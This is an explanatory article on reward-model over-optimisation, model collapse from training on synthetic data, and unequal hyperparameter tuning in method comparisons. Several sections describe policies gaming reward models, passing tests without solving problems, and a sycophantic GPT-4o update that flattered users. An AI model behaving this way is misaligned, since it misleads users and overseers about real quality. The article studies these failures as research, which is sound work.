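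They raised it in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ replies to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Nothing trains, and the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the policy itself changes, with the KL penalty set to zero in nearly all runs. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance, the gold scores followed these curves:

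$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method. A higher $b$ means that the proxy's errors cancel the gains sooner. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

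$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b - 1}$$

With the illustrative values $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.12$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL distance of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 replies per prompt. The peak score is 0.75, on a scale where the starting policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. Ten replies would give 0.54, and 60,000 would give 0.70. The whole gain would be lost only at about 200 billion replies.

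Reinforcement learning can pass its peak with much less compute. The gold score returns to its starting value when $d$ is $e$, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. Without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would return to its starting score after about 2,700.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to 1,000 replies, and it still predicted the gold scores well when tested up to 60,000. The exact shape for reinforcement learning is less certain, since its formula gives an infinite slope at the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall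 in scores is better established than the logarithm in the formula.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so the policy could gain more before its quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

At any given KL distance from the initial model, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but no better gold scores, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their other hyperparameters. If it holds, good replies depend on limiting optimisation, and the penalty is only one way to do that.

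### What the gold model cannot measure

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so it cannot measure that model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, which looks like over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 described how potholes let water through and damage passing vehicles. It doesn't answer the riddle, but the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave "A sponge".

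The design may understate the problem in other ways. The labels always matched the gold model's scores, whereas Stiennon's labellers agreed with the researchers only 77 per cent of the time. The proxies and the gold model were also the same kind of network, so they may share errors that the experiment would not detect.

But many of the proxies were tiny. In the main experiments that varied the amount of data, they had 12 million parameters, far fewer than a developer would normally use for a reward model. Gao and colleagues also did not retrain the proxies on the policy's new replies. It is also hard to know how far to trust the gold model on very strange text, because its training did little to prepare it for such text. Its errors there could distort the late part of the curve in either direction.

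Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all replies are relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, they proved that no method can improve the average true reward by more than

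$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second limit holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the true reward of each reply could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the mean.

Stiennon's full dataset had 64,832 comparisons. If every reply were relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), the second limit would be 11.8, so increasing the KL distance beyond about 12 could bring no further gain. The usable gymnastics summary, at a KL distance of 9, is within that limit, and the garbled one, at 260, is far beyond it. This check is rough, because $p$ must be below 1 and the sweep used an earlier reward model. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 2.3. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons,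 the predicted dependence on data explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the measured gains. The theorem limits the gain but does not imply that quality must fall beyond the limit.

### The dispute over human ratings

Stiennon's sweep was used as evidence in an argument about AI risk in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. The post is a dialogue between the invented characters Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects AI built with them to kill everyone. Commenters continued the argument in the characters' voices, and the one who wrote Doomimir's lines did not necessarily agree with all of them.

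Doomimir had complained that nobody could say how a small KL distance affected anything people care about. Simplicia pointed to the sweep, in which moving slightly away from the starting model helped and moving further hurt. She suspected that the "pls halp" style would improve with a larger reward model than the 1.3-billion-parameter one used there, and Gao's results for larger proxies fit that guess. She was most encouraged that researchers could produce and study such failures while the models were still too weak to be dangerous.

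Doomimir replied that human ratings were still the measure of success, so the sweep could not reveal errors that human raters miss. Raters may reward a popular falsehood, detailed citations they have no time to check, or advice that works now but does harm decades later, as leaded petrol did. If a policy learned to exploit such mistakes, the human preference curve would go up. Doomimir argued that researchers need a better standard than the training labels to detect this. One way is to train on labels from a weak model and check the result against what people know, as OpenAI had done in another experiment.

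The early GPT-2 project offers some support to each side. Its labellers were in a hurry, and could work fastest by choosing whichever summary copied from the original text, so the ratings rewarded copying. The researchers noticed that this was not what they wanted, and in the later project Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The ratings had hidden an error, and people found and corrected it. But the researchers could correct it because they could judge a summary better than a hurried labeller. They would have no such check on a task that nobody can judge well.

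Simplicia also pointed out that neural networks learn well despite bad labels. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one. A commenter answered that this works only while the correct label is the most common. In the same experiments, when one wrong label was as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90 per cent to about 50. Human raters who share a misconception can make a wrong answer the most common label, and a reward model would then learn the misconception.

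They also disagreed about which behaviour a KL penalty discourages. Simplicia expected threats or bribes aimed at the raters to be far from the starting model. According to another comment, ordinary web text contains plenty of threats and promises. If the starting model would offer a bribe in one reply in 1,000, a policy that always offered one could be at a KL distance of only $\log 1000$, or 6.9, which is less than that of the usable gymnastics summary. The penalty discourages text that is improbable under the starting model, whether or not it is harmful.

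### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail for a purely statistical reason. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reply's score $U$ as its true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

The result depends on how often the starting model's replies have extremely large errors. The error is light-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as with a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

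Consider a policy that copies the starting model, except that a fraction $10/t$ of its replies have errors above $t$. This raises its average reward by roughly 10 or more. The KL cost depends on how rare such replies were to begin with:

| Error threshold $t$ | Share of replies with such errors | KL cost if their original chance was $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
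|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors become rarer and larger, whereas with the light tail it is about 10 however the policy arranges the errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that the heavy-tail result holds for every heavy-tailed reward. However heavily KL divergence is weighted, some policies get an enormous average reward with almost no penalty. Nearly all their replies are the same as the starting model's, so on average they need be no better than it.

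They also proved a more hopeful result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. Gao and colleagues give the simplest case, in which both follow bell curves. A fixed share of every gain in score is then real, equal to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

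If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real, and true quality never falls.

Quality fell in both sets of experiments, so the errors there cannot have been of this harmless kind. Heavy tails don't obviously explain the fall, because they would let a policy leave almost all its replies unchanged, whereas the over-optimised summaries all changed in the same way. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was the policy moving to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Stiennon's larger reward model did favour length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the new version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

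Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text from an ordinary chat model roughly followed a bell curve, though one reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found in 1 per cent of its replies would have had a KL distance of 13.35 and an average reward only about 0.026 higher. Such a small gain at that KL distance suggests a light tail.

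The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that both the reward and the KL distance would keep growing under an ordinary penalty, which might let true quality grow too. They were more worried about training that holds the KL distance to a fixed target. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward, because a capped reward has no heavy tail.

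### Over-optimisation in ordinary training

People who train these models report the same rise and fall even when they aren't trying to produce it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a recurring pattern in which the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. Its symptoms include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before. These are much harder to notice than an output like "pls halp". Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that developers can't run this kind of training for long because the model soon learns to game the reward model.

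The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a similar reason in 2025 for not using a neural reward model to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It had found that a policy may exploit a neural reward model in large-scale reinforcement learning, and it used rules to check answers instead. A score for a right or wrong answer has an upper limit, so the heavy-tail theorem does not apply to it. A policy can still exploit a faulty check, for instance by passing a program's tests without solving the problem.

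The failure therefore seems to begin within the range that developers reach in practice, although a KL distance of 260 is outside that range. The models they release may still not be over-optimised, because a developer who notices the decline can stop the run or go back to an earlier copy, as BigGAN's developers did. A large share of training runs could pass their peak even if few released models have. Estimating either rate would require records from many ordinary runs, including those that developers abandoned.

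Checks before release catch only the faults they cover. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* collects reactions to the company's explanation. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that it had no specific evaluation for sycophancy before deployment. This failure occurred in normal use and is close to what Doomimir described, since people often reward agreement. But users noticed it quickly. Because this is a single case and the ratings reward was added to other training signals, it can't show how much harm came from that reward or from optimizing it too far.

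### Refreshing the reward model

If a policy goes wrong because it has moved beyond the reward model's training data, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of its new replies and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout. The gold score becomes

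$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

so refreshing adds $b\,d \log k$. Setting the slope to zero again puts the peak at $k$ times the original distance, and makes it $k$ times as high. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, one reward model takes the policy to a gold score of 1.8 at a KL distance of 20. Four would take it to 7.2 at a distance of about 320. That is probably too good to be true. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction, and expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

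Practical experience supports a more modest version of this claim. The GPT-2 project got its best summaries with a reward model that kept learning, despite the trouble this caused. An earlier project by OpenAI and DeepMind found in 2017 that a reward model trained only on data collected beforehand could lead to bizarre behaviour in simulated tasks. Stiennon and colleagues got good results with a reward model that stayed fixed while each policy trained against it. But they had collected comparisons in several batches and included summaries from their latest policies, so their success depended partly on refreshing the reward model's training data.

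When an image generator trains alongside a discriminator, the discriminator that scores its images is constantly updated. BigGAN was trained this way and still collapsed eventually, so frequent updates do not guarantee stable training. A discriminator also has an advantage over a reward model because its labels are always correct. New human comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but if the raters are wrong, every update will teach it the same error.

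## Training a model on its own output with the real data removed

A generative model can deteriorate when its training data come from an earlier model, even without the fixed judge that a policy trains against in over-optimisation. Suppose a developer trains a model on human writing, has it write a new training set of the same size, trains a second model on that set alone, and repeats the process. Each model learns the errors of the one before, and the writing gradually loses its variety. Researchers call this model collapse. It differs from the collapse of BigGAN, which happened within a single training run.

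Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish an early stage of collapse, in which rare material disappears, from a late stage, in which the output barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse mainly to the limited size of each training set. If a word occurs once in a million-word text, a model that has learned its frequency perfectly will still leave it out of a new million-word text about 37 per cent of the time, and later models then cannot learn it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derived formulas for how long words last. By their formulas, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 16 per cent for a word that occurred once in the original text and about 82 per cent for one that occurred ten times, while a word that occurred 100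 times is almost certain to survive.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Shumailov's team took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to generate another dataset, and so on. They ran the whole experiment five times.

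They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without the original data lost some of this performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That could mean a rise from 20 to 28 (40 per cent) or a rise of 20 to 28 points above 34 (59 to 82 per cent). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimated from the graph in an earlier version of the paper that the final perplexity was 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, which fits the smaller rise.

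The errors were more obvious in the text itself. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage on Revival architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Much of the text was repetitive, but penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

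In another version, the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original data into each generation's training, and performance fell only slightly. This suggests that a little real data prevents much of the decline, but these models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

Shumailov and his co-workers generated text with beam search instead of drawing tokens at random, which probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for the most probable text and, as with the biased coin, that text can leave out much of what a model has learned. Some variety would then disappear before the next model started to train. The experiment is still good evidence for an existence claim, since the procedure damaged a language model in all five runs.

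### A bell curve that narrows

The same process is easier to follow with a bell curve in place of a language model. Draw $M$ numbers from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Fit a new curve to them, using their average $\hat\mu$ as its mean and their average squared distance from $\hat\mu$ as its variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(x_j - \hat\mu)^2$$

Then draw $M$ new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and repeat. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because $\hat\mu$ sits in the middle of the sample and the true mean usually does not:

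$$\sum_j (x_j - \hat\mu)^2 = \sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2 - M(\hat\mu - \mu)^2$$

The first term on the right averages $M\sigma^2$. The second averages $\sigma^2$, since the mean of $M$ numbers has a variance of $\sigma^2/M$. Dividing the difference by $M$ gives the expected variance after one generation, and repeating the step gives it after $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

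With $M = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent per generation. It halves after 69 generations and reaches 1 per cent of its original value after about 460.

Statisticians often divide by $M - 1$ to remove this bias, and then the expected variance never changes. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance in any one run falls to zero with probability 1. A simpler example shows how both can be true. Suppose a number rises by 50 per cent or falls by 50 per cent, with equal chances. Its average stays the same, but a rise and a fall together leave only 75 per cent of it. In most long runs the number shrinks, while a few runs with enormous values keep the average up. For the bell curve with $M = 100$ and a starting variance of 1, the figures are roughly these:

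| Generations | Average variance, dividing by $M$ | Median run, dividing by $M$ | Average variance, dividing by $M-1$ | Median run, dividing by $M-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.006 |

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for this reason that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single run. A developer can afford to train only one sequence of large models, and an average over many hypothetical sequences is a poor guide to what will happen in that one.

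Larger samples slow the process. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance takes about 693,000 generations to halve. Schaeffer and colleagues applied a similar calculation to the public stock of text, which they estimated at about a quadrillion tokens, and concluded that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Rare words are much more likely to be lost, because their survival depends on how often they occur, not on the size of the whole text. The Wikipedia models deteriorated within nine generations, so this slow narrowing is unlikely to be the main cause of their deterioration. Beam search and the networks' own errors are more plausible causes.

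### Keeping the earlier data

The stress condition in the bell-curve calculation, and in the Wikipedia runs without original data, is that the experimenter discards all earlier data at each step. But on the web, new machine-written pages add to the older pages instead of replacing them.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore restored the missing part, one of the checks described earlier, by adding each model's output to all the data that came before. They first worked out the effect for a linear model, which predicts a number from $d$ measurements. The first model learns from $T$ real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. It then supplies new answers to the same examples, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. Elvis Dohmatob and others had already shown that if the new answers replace the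 old ones, the expected error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times n$$

which grows without limit. Gerstgrasser and his co-authors proved that if the answers accumulate, the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The $i$th batch of answers makes up only $1/i$ of the training set when it is added, so its noise shifts the fitted rule by only $1/i$ as much. Because the error is a squared distance, the noise adds only $1/i^2$ as much to the expected error. These fractions add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so no later model has an expected error more than about 64 per cent above the first model's.

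Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might be the real reason for the improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers considered a third scheme, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. The error then grows with the sum of $1/i$. Taking the first model's error as 1, the three schemes compare as follows:

| Model | Old data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
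|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More synthetic data greatly slows the damage, but in this model the damage is limited only if the old data is kept. For the bell curve, *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that more data can keep the variance from collapsing even when each new dataset replaces the last, if the size of the datasets grows faster than linearly.

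Gerstgrasser's team then trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were machine-written. Each generation was a new model trained from scratch. Under replacement, the error on the original stories rose at every model size, and by the eighth generation one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Large, purely synthetic training sets still made the models worse, though more slowly, as the linear model predicts. Errors also rose faster when the researchers set the models to favour their most probable tokens, which supports the suspicion about beam search in the Wikipedia experiment.

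The results for other kinds of data were less clear-cut. Under replacement, a diffusion model for the shapes of drug molecules got much worse in its first synthetic generation and then hardly changed. With accumulation, its error stayed roughly constant for all eight generations. For faces, the team used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Under replacement, they eventually produced nearly the same face every time. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared and the error kept rising slowly. Gerstgrasser and his colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different network and far fewer images, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

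Together these experiments are good evidence that a sequence of models trained on earlier models' output stays usable if the original data remain in the training set, and usually fails if they do not. The results on faces show that keeping the original data may not preserve everything.

### Limited compute and small synthetic shares

If each generation's data is added to the training set, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, so the developer needs more and more computing power. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. The models still got worse, though slowly. So far developers have used more data each time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. This may not continue, and a developer who stopped using more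 data would be closer to Kazdan's case than to Gerstgrasser's, in which the amount of training data kept growing.

A different objection is that synthetic data can do harm even in small amounts. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analysed a linear model that trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. If $n$ is the total number of examples, $p$ the synthetic share and $c^2$ a measure of how far the synthetic source departs from the truth, then for large $n$ the error is roughly

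$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $n$ is a million. With only real data, the error is 0.0001. A synthetic share of 1 per cent doubles it, and a share of 10 per cent makes it about 100 times as large. Further data could at most halve the error at the 1 per cent share and would hardly reduce it at 10 per cent. In a test with small GPT-2 models and children's stories, moderate synthetic shares slowed the gains from additional data. Dohmatob and colleagues predicted that the gains would eventually stop, but they had not observed this.

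Gerstgrasser asks whether later models are much worse than the first, while Dohmatob asks whether they are as good as they would be with the same amount of real data, so both can be right. In the linear example, the hundredth training set is 100 times as large as the first. If all of it were real, the error would be a hundredth of the first model's, but with accumulated synthetic data it is 1.63 times the first model's. Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but the added synthetic data do almost nothing to improve the model.

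Neither analysis includes new human writing, which people keep adding to the web. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell curve whose training set grows by a mixture of fresh real and synthetic numbers, with no labels to tell them apart. They proved that with any fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually converges to the true one. The speed depends on $\alpha$, the synthetic share of each new batch. If $N$ is the total amount of data, the squared error of the mean shrinks like

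$$\frac{1}{N} \;\text{ for } \alpha < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{N^{2(1-\alpha)}} \;\text{ for } \alpha > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Halving the error takes twice as much data when less than half of each batch is synthetic, 32 times as much when 90 per cent is synthetic, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when 99 per cent is. In an experiment that repeatedly trained diffusion models on small photographs, every later model was better than the first as long as each batch contained some real images, although with a high synthetic share the improvement eventually stopped.

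### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, a rise without limit, the loss of rare data, the loss of all variety, and the appearance of material that the original data would never contain. In one experiment, the error of a StyleGAN2 face generator trained partly on synthetic faces had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called the rise in error collapse. Gerstgrasser's group cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since the error had levelled off.

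The Wikipedia result is also ambiguous. The models' perplexity levelled off, so the result does not show error growing without limit, but later models produced strange text that the first would not have written. The theorem about bell curves involves two separate failures. The variance shrinks to zero, and the mean drifts, which increases the expected distance from the original data. That distance would grow even if the variance did not shrink.

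Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of quality is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will probably lose some rare material, and nobody knows how much. Several of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are partly defending their own result. Even so, their conclusion fits both the generated faces that lost their glasses and the generated stories that stayed coherent.

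### Machine-written text on the web

The synthetic share of new text is no longer small. A study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford University, reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, found that AI had written all or part of about 35 per cent of newly published websites by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite classified 55,400 English-language web pages and found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI reached 48 per cent within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed at around half since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 23 or 24 per cent of all crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and finds that the increase is speeding up. The two trends do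 not necessarily conflict, because Graphite counted only new articles and lists, while the August estimate covers pages of every kind and age. All these figures depend on imperfect detectors, which flag some pages from before language models were in common use.

In Turgeman and Tirer's model, learning starts to slow down when about half the data are synthetic. That threshold can't be applied directly to language models, because their data are far more complicated than a bell curve and developers filter web data for quality before training on it, although no filter can reliably pick out machine-written text. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that models are also trained on the output of other companies' models, not only on that of their own predecessors.

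Developers also use synthetic data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes NVIDIA's framework for producing it, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the source of that data is stable. Collapse depends on whether errors can build up from model to model. Checking the data may also help. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that models verify their own output as a substitute for scarce real data.

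The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing natural text with machine-made paraphrases of it could bring substantial benefits. Invented textbook-style passages often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and the damage resembled model collapse. A paraphrase keeps much of the original's human-written content, which may be why it does less harm.

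The Wikipedia experiment cannot show how often models collapse in normal use, because developers do not normally discard all their human data and train each model only on its predecessor's output. To measure that, researchers could collect the training datasets that many developers used in successive years and train a model of the same size on an equal amount of each. They would test each model on unseen human writing from the same year, scoring rare words, minority dialects and obscure facts separately because an average score could hide their loss. For each dataset, they would also train a second model after replacing as much of the machine-written text as they could identify with human writing. The share of datasets on which the first model did clearly worse than the second would estimate how often synthetic data does harm in practice. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether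 the harm was building up.

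## Choosing hyperparameters that make a method fail

Brock and colleagues changed BigGAN's learning rates on purpose to see what would break, but researchers can also choose bad settings by accident. A researcher who introduces a new method usually compares it with an older one, called the baseline. The researcher may tune the new method for weeks but run the baseline with its default settings, search a range that leaves out the values the baseline needs, or copy settings that worked for a different model. The baseline then does badly, and readers may blame the older method rather than its settings.

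Hyperparameters had a large effect on the Wasserstein GAN, a GAN variant whose discriminator returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its Fréchet inception distance (FID, where lower is better) fell from 154.5 with recommended settings to 55.2 after a search for better ones.

### Equal tuning for seven GANs

Both figures come from *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017), which compared seven kinds of GAN and gave each the same chance to succeed. The GANs differed mainly in their losses and gradient penalties. All but one used the same pair of networks, and the exception had a discriminator of similar size. The researchers also included a variational autoencoder for comparison.

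For each method and dataset, they drew 100 random combinations of settings. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and the discriminator got one or five updates per generator update. They kept the combination with the lowest FID and trained it 50 more times from random starting parameters, to tell a good setting from a lucky run. The table gives the average scores for five of the eight methods, excluding outliers.

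| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 23.8 | 58.7 | 155.7 | 85.7 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the GANs can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that no variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. They suggested that reported improvements may come more from computing budgets than from better algorithms. The ranking also depended on the data. The Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty was the worst of the seven GANs on digits and the best on faces.

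Calling the results "similar" overstates how close they were on faces, where the best GAN's FID was less than half the worst's. The plain Wasserstein GAN also had a lower average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though the difference on digits was negligible. The study is therefore good evidence that tuning explains part of the differences in earlier comparisons, but weaker evidence that the methods are equally good. A weakness can also remain after equal tuning. The autoencoder had as many tuning attempts as the GANs and still came last on every dataset.

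Results also varied between restarts with the same settings. On CIFAR-10, one variant with a squared-error loss averaged 87.1 with a standard deviation of 47.5, so a researcher who trained it once could have reported either a good result or a very bad one.

### BigGAN's list of failed ideas

Brock and colleagues published a list of techniques that had not helped BigGAN. They warned that a researcher may report that a technique does not work when it only failed in one form on one problem, and that this conclusion could "close off potentially fruitful avenues of research".

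One item on the BigGAN researchers' own list supports the warning. Doubling the number of layers by adding an extra block at each stage made the images worse, but the same researchers later overcame the problem with BigGAN-deep, a deeper version that uses a different kind of block. From the first result alone, someone could have concluded that BigGAN was already deep enough.

The BigGAN paper also reports trying the Wasserstein loss. Even with gradient penalties and some brief retuning, training stayed stable for only a few thousand iterations. The same loss had done well on much smaller networks in Lucic's experiments. Because the retuning was brief, the result can't show whether the loss is unsuited to networks of BigGAN's size or whether a longer search would have found settings that worked.

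BigGAN's successful settings were also partly carried over from tests under different conditions. Brock and colleagues tested 49 pairs of learning rates with smaller batches of images. For the large batches they eventually used, they tried only halving and doubling the best pair.

### From a search to a conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, turned this problem into a formal one. They start with three definitions:

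- A hyperparameter search combines a training algorithm, a model and a dataset with a rule for trying settings, such as testing every point on a grid or drawing settings at random. Someone also has to choose the grid or the random distribution. The search returns the best setting it finds.
- A log records every choice and measurement in a search, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.
- A conclusion function $\mathcal{F}$ takes a set of logs and returns statements about the algorithms. A common one compares each algorithm's best result:

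$$\mathcal{F}(\{\ell_{\text{SGD}}, \ell_{\text{Adam}}\}) = \{\text{SGD outperforms Adam}\}$$

SGD and Adam are optimisers, the algorithms that decide how to change a network's parameters at each step of training. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, moves each parameter in proportion to the current slope of the loss. Heavy Ball adds momentum by using a running total of recent slopes. Adam is adaptive, which means that it scales each parameter's step according to how large that parameter's slopes have been:

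$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m$ is an average of recent slopes, $v$ is an average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

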